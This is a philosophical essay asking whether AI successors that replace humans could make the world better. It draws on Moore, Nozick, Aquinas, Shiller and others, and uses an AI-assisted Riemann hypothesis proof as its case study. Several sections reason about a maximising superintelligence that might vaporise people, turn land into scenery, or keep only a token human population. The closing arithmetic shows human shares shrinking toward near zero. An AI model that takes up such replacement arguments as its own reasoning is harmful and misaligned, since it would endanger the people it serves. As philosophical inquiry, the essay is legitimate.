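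So unconscious knowledge is probably possible, but it may not be valuable. A perfectionist can accept that a system knows a theorem but deny that this makes anything better, as someone might deny that an unseen canyon's beauty makes the world better. Bradford questions a similar assumption about welfare, arguing in a paper abstract on PhilPeople that philosophers need a compelling rationale to assume that only conscious beings can have it. That is a fair criticism of those who rule out unconscious successors, but anyone who wants to replace us with them still needs a positive reason to think their knowledge would be worth having.

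### What people knew about the Riemann hypothesis

Many people care more about understanding why something is true than about knowing that it is. In November 2026, it became possible to know that the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, is true without understanding why. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers. The conjecture is that, apart from some well-understood "trivial" cases, the function is zero only at points whose real part is one half. This means that the number of primes up to any point stays about as close as possible to a standard estimate. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI system, Claude.

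*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of Alpöge's account. Alpöge had the two of them combine two ideas from a simplified "toy" setting, and guided the work to the right place to apply them. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The one detail he picked out for fellow mathematicians was Claude's suggestion that, for a sum of length X, a chain of constructions called theta lifts should have length equal to the square root of X. The work took about six weeks from an OpenAI result on 6 October that supplied one of its starting points.

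Alpöge acknowledged that he released the argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it, and that he had little command of one of the fields it uses. He also acknowledged that his description of the parts where Claude was the expert more or less paraphrased a machine-written summary, which he thought might make no sense.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the day after its release. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and volunteers had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and run it through several independent checkers. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a further check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors and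 no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

So people knew that the hypothesis was true, about as securely as they knew anything in mathematics, but they did not know why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". A 265-page guide that Rubinstein wrote with three AI systems shows roughly how far human understanding had got two days after the release. It deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims, none of which it proves outright.

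An earlier case went differently. In August, Claude was working on the Riemann hypothesis and found a related result instead. According to Anthropic, Claude recommended that a human number theorist check the findings, and Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman examined them to understand what was new and how it related to earlier results.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede think that a proof nobody can follow lacks most of what mathematicians want from proofs. A traditional proof lets readers check the result themselves, without trusting anyone, and gives them ideas to pass on and build on. Almost everyone who now believes the Riemann hypothesis does so because they trust computers and the people who ran them.

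"Empty" seems too strong, because knowing that the hypothesis is true is worth something even to people who can't say why. De Toffoli and Duede's complaint is also about human understanding, and it leaves open whether Claude understands the proof. Claude suggested the length of the chain, and five days after the release, Anthropic staff working with Claude posted a version of only 76,000 lines. We would take this sort of thing as a sign of understanding in a graduate student. But McBurnett reports the mathematician Terence Tao's view that AI's record in explaining mathematics is "decidedly mixed", because it dwells on trivialities and rushes past the interesting parts, as people do when they don't know which parts matter. Claude probably has a good deal of understanding if understanding a proof is an ability to explain, adapt and simplify it, but if it includes the experience of seeing why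 something is true, we can't tell without knowing whether Claude is conscious.

Successors might read Lean as easily as we read English. They could then check proofs for themselves and share the ideas in them, so a proof like this one would give them everything De Toffoli and Duede want from a proof, even if it gave humans only a certificate.

### Whose achievement was it?

The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated Alpöge "on this achievement". Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on the proof as the turning point when they saw that AI was now better than humans at what may be the hardest kind of thinking. Both reactions are understandable, but the communities credit Alpöge, while Yates credits AI.

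On Bradford's theory, the achiever has to find the process difficult and carry it out competently. Alpöge clearly made an effort. He had been preparing for this problem since he was a student, and he mentions all-nighters and a physical toll. But by his own account he was out of his element in the last part of the argument. Claude was competent there, but may not have made the kind of effort the theory requires. So possibly nobody met both conditions for the whole proof.

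It is more natural to treat the proof as a joint achievement, as when a team climbs a mountain that no member could have climbed alone. Alpöge's share is itself an achievement, since bringing the work to the right setting was hard and took skill. Whether the last and most impressive part is also an achievement depends on whether Claude can try; if it can't, that part is an excellent piece of mathematics that nobody achieved.

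According to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026) ("Riemann hypothesis 'proved' twice in one night, and neither humans nor AI won"), a few hours after the release the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted another attempt at the problem, a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on it for twelve years without using AI. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their AI coding agents translated the manuscript into Lean and found that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

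If so, Masullo has not proved it. But in another abstract on PhilPeople, Bradford holds that some failures are as valuable as achievements because they contain the same effort and competence. She adds that failures can also be bad in themselves. On a view like this, Masullo's twelve years may have been more valuable than Claude's six weeks, and a successor that succeeded wherever we failed would not necessarily realise more value than we did.

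### Deep truths and second discoveries

On Hurka's measure of theoretical rationality, deep and general truths count for more than isolated facts, because they explain so much else. The Riemann hypothesis does well by this standard, because mathematicians had already proved many theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then...". The bare certificate established the conclusions of all these theorems at once, which gave people a good deal of connected knowledge about what follows from the hypothesis. But they still didn't know what the hypothesis follows from, and a being that grasped this as well would know the theorem more deeply. This is probably successors' clearest advantage, since seeing deep connections often means holding a great deal in mind at once, and human memory is small.

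Suppose successors already know why the hypothesis is true, and humans eventually work it out for themselves. On the single-peak view, which gives most of the credit to whoever gets there first, the second discovery adds little. But if knowledge is good in whoever has it, a student who follows Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes has something as valuable as Euclid had. Achievement doesn't depend on being first either. Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was largely self-taught, rediscovered results that European mathematicians already knew, and their earlier discoveries did not make his any easier. Human knowledge and achievement could therefore keep their value even if successors had done everything before us.

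A second proof can also improve on the first. Tao, whom McBurnett quotes, thinks that the most valuable part of the process is finding a theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof". Alpöge would probably agree. He bets that most of the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which runs to about 60,000 pages when written out, will turn out to be unnecessary (Landymore 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

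Copying raises a different problem, because how much successors know in total depends partly on how many of them there are, which may not be obvious. A successor could pass on everything it knew to a million others by duplicating a file. The recipients would have achieved nothing, but the amount of knowledge in the world would rise enormously, with very little effort, if each of them counted as a separate knower. It would hardly rise at all if they were really one mind running in a million places.

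### Scott Alexander's conditions

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander considers which successors he could accept and imagines two futures. In one, AIs are rather like cleverer humans, making art and asking philosophical questions that are too advanced for us to follow. In the other, a system built to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. The machines are immensely capable in both futures, so Alexander needs conditions other than capability to tell acceptable successors from the rest.

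Alexander's first condition is consciousness. He thinks its permanent disappearance from the universe would be a loss, and perhaps a total loss. With luck, anything clever enough to outcompete us will be conscious. But perhaps only a few kinds of information processing produce consciousness, in which case developers who select systems for their results may never hit on one.

Some philosophers think this condition is the wrong one. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that an AI that felt nothing could in principle have a sense of justice and a conception of the good, the capacities Rawls required of a person for political purposes. Such a system would have a status like ours, and could presumably care about knowledge for its own sake. But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that today's systems have these capacities or that later ones will develop them on their own.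 Someone would probably have to build them in deliberately. Greater capability would not guarantee that an AI met either their condition or Alexander's.

Alexander would also be more willing to accept successors if they were clearly separate individuals. Millions of instances of one model can run at once, but together they might be more like a hive mind than a nation, and separate individuals may not be the best way to organise AI labour. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that an instance lasting only a few minutes could be sentient, but it is much less clear whether it could be a person, since Rawls had in mind capacities that people exercise over a whole life.

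The remaining conditions are art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Almost any goal gives a system some reason to do science, and even the paperclip maker would study physics. But it would stop once further physics no longer helped it make paperclips, and it might never look at prime numbers. Art is even less certain to continue. Alexander suggests that it may come mostly from our drive to impress one another, and that music may be a by-product of how human brains are built. Minds with a different design might have neither, and intense optimisation for a single goal could remove both. These are guesses about evolution, and current AI systems do write poems and songs on request, though such systems might stop if there were no people left to ask.

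Alexander doubts that merging humans with AI would secure all of these traits for long, although the merged beings would start out with ours. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster and a program together could beat a program alone. After that, the human no longer added anything. The partnership between Alpöge and Claude may belong to a similar period in mathematics. If so, purely artificial successors would soon outperform the merged ones, and we would again have to ask what those successors were like.

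### Which successors would have the goods themselves?

Conscious successors would have knowledge and achievements in the same sense as we do if they believed things for good reasons, understood how their beliefs fitted together and worked at problems they found hard. If one scale applies to both kinds of being, they could have much more of each. But the fourth premise would hold only if their extra energy use did not cancel out this advantage. Conscious successors that found nothing hard would still have the knowledge, but on Bradford's theory they would have achieved little.

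It is disputed whether knowledge and achievement would be worth having for successors that acted on beliefs and goals but felt nothing. On most theories of belief, such successors could know things, and they might achieve things if effort doesn't have to be felt. A system that made proofs or paintings but had no beliefs about them and no interest in them would produce only the outward results of knowledge and achievement. Those results might be very useful to people who could read the proofs or look at the paintings. But if the system had taken the resources that kept such people alive, a perfectionist who values knowledge and achievement would have to count the exchange as a loss, however many theorems the system proved.

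## Can beauty or complexity have value without anyone to experience it?

Knowledge and achievement require a mind, so a perfectionist who values only these has to care whether successors have minds. Beauty and complexity don't seem to require one. A canyon keeps its colours and proportions whether or not anyone visits it. If beauty and complexity are good in themselves, a world could be valuable with nobody in it, human or successor.

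### Moore's two worlds

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that it would be irrational to try to make nature beautiful if nobody could ever look at it. He thought that people who call beauty objective mean only that one standard of beauty holds for all minds. He accepted that an artist may work without thinking of an audience, but he held that beauty and knowledge are worth seeking only so far as they make human existence happier or more excellent.

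In the same passage, Sidgwick wrote that we cannot take "the existence of beings above the human" as a practical end. He was thinking mainly of God, and found it rather impious to suppose that we could improve God's existence. He set aside other intelligences because nobody could yet discuss scientifically how our actions might affect them. That was reasonable in the nineteenth century, but it no longer applies once engineers can build such intelligences.

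Moore replied in *Principia Ethica* (1903) with a thought experiment about two worlds that nobody has ever lived in or ever could. One is the most beautiful world we can imagine, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion. The other is the ugliest, a single heap of filth. Moore thought it better that the beautiful world should exist, and he added that if we could produce nothing better than beauty, we would have a duty to produce it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, this was one of the book's most contested claims, and some environmental ethicists now make similar claims about nature.

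It is hard to imagine a sunset without, in a way, looking at it, so anyone who compares the two worlds may be reacting to the imagined view. A duller example partly avoids this problem. Suppose you could press a button to turn a lump of slag into a perfect crystal, inside a sealed box that nobody will ever open. Many people would probably press it if they had nothing to lose, but few would give up a pleasant afternoon to do so. If so, unseen beauty might decide between otherwise equal options but not outweigh much else.

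Moore's definition of beauty also fits poorly with his claim. He proposed that a thing is beautiful if admiring it is good in itself. On this definition, calling a waterfall beautiful means that it is an essential part of something good, namely somebody's appreciation of it. This does not imply that the waterfall is good when nobody is there.

Moore himself backed away from this view later in *Principia Ethica*, where he called the value of unseen beauty negligible compared with that of being conscious of beauty. In *Intrinsic Value*, the last chapter of his *Ethics* (1912), he wrote that nothing seems to be good in itself unless it contains both some feeling and some other form of consciousness. On this view, neither of the two lifeless worlds has any value. He also thought that every intrinsic good seems to be a complex whole with a considerable variety of parts, but he pointed out that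 bad and indifferent things can be complex too, so complexity does not guarantee value.

### Wholes worth more than their parts

If an unseen waterfall and bare awareness are each worth almost nothing, it is puzzling that awareness of a waterfall should be worth a great deal. Moore's explanation is that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of the values of its parts, which he called the principle of organic unities. For example, Heathwood (2013) notes in *Organic Unities* that an ugly patch of colour can make a painting more beautiful.

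Suppose a woman is admiring a real waterfall, and that her admiration alone has a value of 5 and the waterfall alone has a value of 1. Moore adds a third value, say 20, for the combination, because she is admiring something that exists.

- She admires the real waterfall: 5 + 1 + 20 = 26.
- She has an identical experience in a dream: 5.
- The waterfall is there but nobody comes: 1.

The numbers are invented, but they follow Moore's ranking. Changing the waterfall's own value from 1 to 0 barely changes the first case, so Moore could give up the view that unseen beauty has value and still think that real beauty matters enormously to those who see it.

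The principle also applies to bad things. Moore thought that a wicked person's suffering is bad, but that wickedness together with punishment can be less bad than wickedness alone. If the wickedness is worth −10, the pain −5 and the fit between them +8, the total is −7, which is better than −10.

Moore put the extra value in the whole because he believed that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic features. On this view, which Tucker (2017) still defends in *The Concept of Intrinsic Goodness*, the waterfall doesn't become better when someone watches it. Dancy (2003) disagrees, arguing in *Are there organic unities?* that even intrinsic value can vary with context, so the waterfall itself might be worth more when someone is watching. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an account on which the parts change in value can always reach the same total as Moore's.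 A superintelligence deciding what to build would therefore not have to settle the dispute.

The arithmetic of replacement depends on whether organic unities exist. The comparison of hypothetical worlds of humans and successors combined the scores of individual beings. If Moore is right, this leaves out any value that a world has as a whole. The mixed world of 50 humans and 5 successors had a total of 800, against 1,000 for the world of 100 humans. It would come first if the relations between the two kinds of being were worth more than 200. Those relations could equally have negative value. Moore thought it bad to hate what is good, so successors who despised human excellence would lower the total.

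Sidgwick argued that a world without consciousness, and specifically without pleasure, would have no value, and concluded that pleasure is the only ultimate good. Moore used the idea of organic unities to reply that the conclusion doesn't follow even if the premise is true. Pleasure might be necessary for anything to have value, but knowledge or beauty might still add a great deal once pleasure is present. So someone can accept that a universe without consciousness is worthless and still be a perfectionist about the universe we have.

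### Nozick's degrees of unity

The American philosopher Robert Nozick used the phrase "organic unity" for a different idea, and based a general theory of value on it in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). In his sense, something has organic unity to the extent that it unifies diverse material. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* (2021) reconstructs the argument. People tend to prefer paintings that unify many forms, colours and themes to monotonous ones. They prefer Newton's theory to Kepler's because it explains a wider range of facts with the same laws. They also rank humans above worms, and a human body coordinates a greater variety of specialised parts. Nozick inferred that all these rankings follow degree of organic unity, and that it is probably what makes the things valuable. He did not think it was the only value, and allowed that pleasure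 might be another.

The theory does not require an observer, since a tree's parts work together whether or not anyone observes them. It also sets no obvious limit at the human level. A successor that fitted more kinds of perception, knowledge and purpose into one coherent mind would rank above us for the same reason we rank above worms. But a coral reef or a well-designed machine might also score well, so the theory does not obviously favour minds.

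Barrette (2008), in *The Rationality of Self-Revolutions*, explains that Nozick wanted as much diversity as possible brought into a "significant" unity, and illustrates this with a gramophone record. The grooves correspond exactly to the sounds of the performance, but the relations that unify the music, such as those between its notes, lose their significance when they become relations between tiny bumps in vinyl. Similarly, a superintelligence that stored all the world's music as files and got rid of the orchestras would keep the structure but, on Nozick's theory, lose much of the value. But Barrette adds that what counts as significant depends on the purpose of the classification. If only beings with minds have purposes, organic unity may depend on minds more than it first seemed to.

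The evidence for Nozick's theory is thin. Philosophical Disquisitions finds that he cites works that support him but does not systematically survey how people rank things. It also rejects using organic unity to rank human lives, since some people surely unify more diverse material than others, yet their lives are not worth more. A defender of human equality will want to reject ranking successors above humans on the same grounds, but it is difficult to do so after accepting that organic unity ranks humans above worms.

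Nozick also does not say how to weigh diversity against unity. A pure crystal is highly unified but has little diversity, while a rubbish tip is the reverse. Most interesting things lie somewhere between, and a system designed to maximise organic unity would need a rule for how much unity to give up for a little more diversity. It may be wrong to expect a single measure. *Value Theory* (2014) argues that philosophers should unify values where they can, but never by ignoring ones that seem compelling, and that values probably do not all reduce to one.

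### Floridi's informational objects

Luciano Floridi, an Italian philosopher of information, extends moral worth further still. In *The Ethics of Information* (2013), he treats everything that exists as an informational object, roughly a bundle of data together with the operations it can perform or undergo. People, spiders, databases and stones are all informational objects. Floridi thinks each has some moral worth just because it exists, although a stone has very little and other considerations easily override it. He calls evil "entropy", which for him means the destruction or impoverishment of informational objects, not what physicists mean by the word. He thinks we should avoid causing entropy, prevent and remove it where we can, and help informational objects to flourish.

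On this view, wiping out humanity would be a grave wrong, and flattening a lifeless planet to build successors would be a small one. Floridi is mainly concerned with how we should treat the things around us. His principles would make a poor formula for the best possible universe, because a maximiser would need to know how many objects there are, and a beach might count as one object or as a trillion grains of sand. Floridi holds that the answer depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features that someone chooses to observe for some purpose. So his theory, like Nozick's, seemed to leave observers out but turns out to depend on somebody's purposes.

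### Scenery in place of minds

But suppose unseen beauty does have a little value of its own. Moore thought that in practice we should always put greater goods first. Under the total rule, however, small values add up. If an unseen landscape is worth a millionth of a human life, two million unseen landscapes are worth two lives.

Landscapes also need little upkeep. On a planet without weather, they might last for a billion years after the last sculptor had left. A superintelligence that added up beauty might therefore turn the land and energy that people use into scenery. It would have the same reason not to create successors, except as temporary labour. Even a brilliant mind that used a great deal of electricity would be worth keeping only if it added more beauty than the valleys that the same electricity could carve.

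The value of unseen beauty could also be a reason to keep humans, or at least a reason not to replace them with certain successors. The universe presumably contains plenty of beauty already, and successors that mined every planet for materials would spoil it. Someone who only wanted to protect unseen beauty would have little reason to object to a small human population on one planet. The danger to humans comes from trying to produce as much unseen beauty as possible.

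A perfectionist can avoid this conclusion by holding, as Moore later did, that unseen beauty has no value. She might instead hold that no amount of it outweighs a life, as Parfit held that no amount of mild pleasure makes up for losing the best things. But it isn't enough for her to say that its value is very small.

### Why complexity is hard to maximise

Beauty is hard to put into a formula, so anyone designing a goal for a machine might prefer complexity, which mathematicians can define. Brains, rainforests and cathedrals are all complex, and most of what people care about seems to be complex too.

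The best-known definition of complexity is Kolmogorov complexity, named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that produces it, in some fixed programming language. A million ones in a row have very low complexity, because a short program can print "1" a million times. For a million coin tosses, written as ones and zeros, the shortest program almost certainly has to contain more or less the whole list.

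A counting argument shows why. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits but only 2ⁿ − 1 programs shorter than n digits, so at least one string has no shorter program. By the same count, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten digits shorter than itself. Nearly all strings are therefore close to maximum complexity and look like noise.

The length of the shortest exact description is a poor measure of value. Ordinary software can compress an English novel much further than the same letters in random order, so by this measure scrambling the books in a library would make them more valuable. An exact description of a cloud of hot gas would be longer than that of a living body made of the same atoms, so an agent trying to maximise complexity would have a reason to vaporise people. A short program can list all the theorems that follow from a set of axioms, so the first billion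 theorems on its list would have less value than a page of random coin tosses. Valuing simplicity instead would not help, because a string of a million ones would then rank above all of these.

Another difficulty is that no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, we could use it to write a short program that finds and prints the first string with a complexity above a billion. But that short program would produce a string that no short program can produce, which is a contradiction. A superintelligence could estimate complexity by compressing things, but it could not in general be sure that it had found the shortest description.

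### Between order and noise

People usually call something complex when it is neither as uniform as the million ones nor as random as the coin tosses. Milk just poured into coffee floats on top, and an hour later the two have mixed evenly. The interesting swirls appear in between. Scott Aaronson, Sean Carroll and Lauren Ouellette simulated this mixing in 2014, and estimated complexity by blurring a picture of the cup, compressing it and measuring the file size. The file size rose and then fell, although the disorder kept increasing.

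Ricardo López-Ruiz, Héctor Mancini and Xavier Calbet proposed a simple measure with a peak of this kind in 1995. They multiplied disorder by "disequilibrium", the distance from a state in which every possibility is equally likely. A perfect crystal scores zero because it has no disorder, and a gas scores zero because it has no disequilibrium. But if the only possibilities are heads and tails, a biased coin that lands the same way up about 88 per cent of the time scores highest. Such a coin is between order and noise, but few people would think it worth creating for its own sake.

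Two other proposals come closer to what people admire. Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd defined effective complexity as the length of a short description of a thing's regularities, leaving out whatever is random. The million ones have one simple regularity and the coin tosses have almost none, whereas a language or an animal has many. Charles Bennett's "logical depth" is roughly the time a computer needs to produce something from its shortest description. The ones take little time to produce. The coin tosses do too, because the program just copies them out. A deep object has a short description but takes a long time to compute from it.

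Ecosystems probably have more effective complexity than any single animal, since a full account of a rainforest's regularities has to include those of the animals in it. The Earth with humans, their languages and their cities should score higher again. But effective complexity gives little weight to numbers. Anyone who has described one thing can describe an identical copy by adding "and another". People are not identical, but two people's DNA differs at only about one position in a thousand, and the measure might discard much of what distinguishes their lives as accident. A maximiser might keep a few thousand of us as a representative sample. (Variety of kinds may be good in its own right, a possibility that Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, examine.)

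Valuing logical depth seems to give us more reason to preserve living things, but it could also require us to value a table of numbers above any forest. Bennett showed that quick processes are very unlikely to turn something shallow into something deep. Life on Earth is the product of almost four billion years of evolution, so it would be slow to replace if we destroyed it. But a powerful computer could produce even greater depth by repeatedly applying a simple rule to a grid of numbers. The result might be a gigantic table that was useless to everyone and uninteresting to look at.

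Designed structures would probably score higher than evolved ones on either measure, because their designers could optimize for the score, which evolution did not do. Successors would therefore be as open to replacement as we are, unless the highest-scoring structure happened to be a mind. Someone who values complexity can reasonably reply that she meant the complexity of music, friendship or a living forest, not that of the table. But this reply concedes that complexity was only a sign of what she valued.

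### Beauty that someone appreciates

A simpler view is that beauty and complexity matter only when somebody appreciates them. This view, which Moore eventually adopted, avoids assigning value to the empty landscapes and the gigantic table. Even Nozick's theory gives appreciation a role. He holds that celebrating or caring for a valuable thing joins you to it, which creates a further organic unity.

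Moore thought that appreciating beauty requires both perceiving it and feeling the right emotion. A man who heard every note of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony but none of the relations between the notes would miss its beauty, and so would someone who felt the right emotion without hearing the music. Moore also imagined a person who spends eternity enjoying splendid scenery and admirable company that do not exist. He thought a universe containing only this person would be greatly inferior to one in which the scenery and company were real. A superintelligence therefore could not meet Moore's standard by running a great many minds that mistook simulated mountains for real ones.

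None of these conditions mentions humans. Sidgwick usually wrote as if the audience for beauty had to be human, but he once added "or at least minds of some kind". A successor might follow relations in music that are too intricate for any of us. It would also have to feel something, so an unconscious successor would not qualify. A conscious one might appreciate far more than we do.

Moore's other great good, personal affection, also gives little reason to favor existing people, because he understood it mainly as admiration for another person's good qualities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if you love a friend for certain qualities and then meet someone who has slightly more of them, Moore's view implies that you should love the newcomer more. A superintelligence that shared his view would give beautiful things, such as waterfalls, to whoever appreciated them most, and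 would have no special attachment to the people who already enjoyed them.

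## Would a superintelligence that values variety or discovery keep humans?

On Moore's view, one audience for a waterfall can replace another as long as it appreciates the waterfall as much. But many people think the world loses something when a whole kind of thing disappears, even if its replacement is better. They would not think that having more parrots made up for the extinction of the dodo. If variety is good in itself, a superintelligence might have a reason to keep humans that does not depend on how excellent we are. It might also keep us because it wanted to understand us.

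### Angels and stones

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas considered the argument that since an angel is better than a stone, two angels must be better than an angel and a stone. In a passage that appears in Theopolis Institute's *Thomas Affirms Difference* (2013), he calls this reasoning false. He accepts that an angel is better than a stone when each is taken individually, but argues that two natures are better than one, so a universe with angels and other things is better than a universe with angels alone.

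Under the total rule, swapping a stone for a second angel is always an improvement. Aquinas disagrees because he thinks more grades of goodness make a universe more perfect, not more individuals of the same grade. If successors take the place of the angels and humans the place of the stones, his view directly challenges the replacement argument.

Aquinas's reasons, which Lovejoy sets out in *The Great Chain of Being* (1936), are theological. He held that no single species could fully resemble God's goodness, so God made many species that resemble it in different ways. He concluded that a new species adds more to the universe than new individuals of an old one. He also argued that a creature is more like God if it does good to others as well as being good, just as something that lights up its surroundings is more like the sun than something that only glows. Creatures can do good to others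 only if some lack what others have, so he thought inequality was necessary. Successors that looked after humans would have this further goodness, but they could get it equally well by looking after weaker successors.

Someone who doesn't believe in God may still like the conclusion, and Leibniz supports it with everyday examples in his *Theodicy* (1710). The French philosopher Pierre Bayle had objected that a God who loved virtue would have made a world of virtue without any vice. Leibniz replied that virtue is the noblest quality of created things but not the only good one. He points out that Midas was less rich once he had only gold, and that nobody sensible would want a thousand well-bound copies of Virgil in his library or break all his china to have only gold cups. He also writes that God certainly values a man above a lion, but that we can hardly be sure God would prefer one man to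 the whole species of lions. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence might value a successor above a human and still not prefer one successor to the whole of humanity.

According to Daily Philosophy's *A Philosophy Written in the Mountains*, Leibniz thought the best world was the simplest in its principles as well as the richest in variety, so he would not have welcomed every increase in variety. The example of the Virgils is also slightly unfair, because the copies are identical, one reader can use only one of them, and nothing is good or bad for a book. A second angel, though, would presumably be glad to be alive, and so might a second successor. The example is therefore more convincing about impersonal value than about welfare.

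### Every possible kind

Lovejoy used the term "principle of plenitude" for the view that the universe contains every kind of thing that could exist, and is better the more it contains. He traces it to Plato's *Timaeus*, in which the maker of the world sees that it will be incomplete without mortal creatures. Later writers combined this with Aristotle's idea that nature passes from one kind to the next by tiny steps, and pictured everything as a single chain from God down to almost nothing. In the eighteenth century, Alexander Pope warned that removing any link, whether the tenth or the ten-thousandth, would break the chain, which implies that humans are as necessary to it as angels.

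Plenitude describes a universe that an unlimited creator has already filled, but a superintelligence would have limited matter and energy and could never build every possible kind of being. Humans would be one candidate among a vast number, most of which nobody has thought of. Lovejoy shows that the principle was awkward even for Aquinas, whose premises implied that God had to create everything possible and so had no choice. Aquinas avoided this by writing of "many" kinds where his argument required all of them. He also accepted that God could add to what he had made, and that the larger universe would be better. That is a reason to create successors, but not to remove anyone to make room for them.

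Aquinas accepted some evil for the sake of variety. He held that a universe with no evil would be less good than ours, since lions, for example, can't live without killing donkeys. A superintelligence that took this literally might create cruel or miserable kinds of being just because they were missing. Most people who value variety will want to limit it to kinds worth having, which would probably include humans.

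Even then, variety is a reason to preserve kinds rather than individuals, since Aquinas's universe needs only one stone to include stones. It is also unclear whether a kind has to exist now to count towards variety. If everything that has ever existed counts, humans are already part of the universe's variety, as dinosaurs are, and would remain so after we died out. People who mourn extinct species seem to want them to go on existing, and variety is some reason to keep humans only if those people are right to want that.

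Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, explains that for Aquinas humans are the only embodied creatures that can know the truth about God, and that this is the source of our dignity. Riedener argues from this that driving ourselves extinct would be very bad, but sets aside cases in which another intelligence replaces us. Those cases are harder because a successor with a physical body might also be able to know God, and we would then no longer be unique. Aquinas would probably have denied that any machine could know God, because he thought that no bodily organ does the work of the intellect.

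### Shiller on diversity

Shiller considers the objection that we should preserve humanity for the same reasons we preserve gorillas, giant pandas and blue whales. Even if their lives are less valuable than ours, we aren't entitled to wipe them out and settle where they lived. Shiller agrees that something would be lost if we used all the Earth's resources to make as many identical artificial creatures as possible, however good their lives were.

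But successors need not be identical. Humans have similar bodies, minds and interests, so we differ only within fairly narrow limits. Designers could use the same resources to make far more varied artificial creatures. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that superintelligence would kill us all, make a similar point in the book's *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*. Replying to people who expect a superintelligence to want our different perspective, they say it could get more diverse advice from a range of AI minds it had designed, and use less energy.

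This shows that a world without humans could be more varied than ours, but not that nothing would be lost, because a collection with a thousand new kinds and no humans still lacks a kind it could have had. The case for replacing us also depends on the assumption that the resources we use could instead support some other kind that was at least as good to have.

Someone might argue for keeping humans because natural variety is worth more than artificial variety. Shiller has little sympathy with this idea, but points out that humans have done enormous damage to natural variety. A large artificial population could live on part of the Earth's resources and let the rest of the planet return to nature. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants humanity to continue as it is, but it is less effective against someone who wants a smaller and more careful humanity, which would itself be part of nature's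 variety.

Shiller also doubts that it is fair to create beings who are worse off in order to make the world more diverse. We can value what disabled people add to a community without thinking it permissible to cause disabilities. But it is hard to say who would be treated unfairly. Shiller's own argument relies on the fact that our choices determine who exists, so a woman we created for the sake of diversity could not have been a happier artificial creature instead. If she has a good life, she has little reason to object to being created.

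The last reply is the most damaging because it accepts nearly everything that Aquinas and Leibniz said. Shiller suggests that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities and devote the vast majority of resources to artificial creatures. After all, a good library does need one Virgil. (The suggestion sits awkwardly with the worry about fairness. If it is unfair to create a million people for diversity's sake, it is presumably unfair to create a few hundred.)

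How small the token population could be depends on what we want to preserve. A few thousand people could probably avoid inbreeding. But humans now speak about 7,000 languages, and a few thousand people could keep only a handful of them in use. A symphony orchestra needs around a hundred players, schools to train them, and a town big enough to provide an audience. Anyone who values the variety within human life, and not only the survival of our species, would need to keep a much larger population.

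### A square root for each kind

In the example with 100 units of resource, one unit supports a human with an excellence of 10, and ten units support a successor with an excellence of 60. Suppose the value of each kind is the square root of its total excellence, and a world's value is the sum of these values. Each additional human or successor then adds less than the previous one of its kind, but the humans already there don't reduce the value the first successor adds, because it belongs to a new kind.

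- A, with 100 humans, has a value of √1,000, or 31.6.
- B, with 10 successors, has a value of √600, or 24.5.
- C, with 50 humans and 5 successors, has a value of √500 + √300, or 39.7.

This is the first rule that ranks the mixed world above both others. If humans have h units and successors have s, giving a little more to humans adds value at a rate of ½√(10/h) per unit, and giving a little more to successors adds value at a rate of ½√(6/s). The best split makes these rates equal, which happens when h/s = 10/6. Humans then get 62.5 units and successors get 37.5, and the world's value is 40.

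So under this rule, each kind gets a share in proportion to how much excellence it yields per unit. Humans get a large share only while our yield compares well with that of other kinds. If engineers improved successors until they yielded 1,000 per unit, our share would fall to 10 parts in 1,010, or about 1 per cent. It would fall further if many new kinds were added, each with its own square root. The last column of the table assumes that the total resources are just enough to support eight billion people.

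| Successors' yield per unit (humans yield 10) | Kinds of successor | Best share for humans | People supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 62.5% | 5 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1% | 80 million |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.01% | 800,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 0.000001% | 80 |

The human share never reaches zero, because the rate for humans becomes enormous when h is very small. But with one kind of successor yielding 1,000 per unit, the best split of the 100 units has a value of 317.8, and giving everything to successors has a value of 316.2. Getting rid of humans would reduce the total value by only half of one per cent, and almost any small advantage elsewhere could make up for that.

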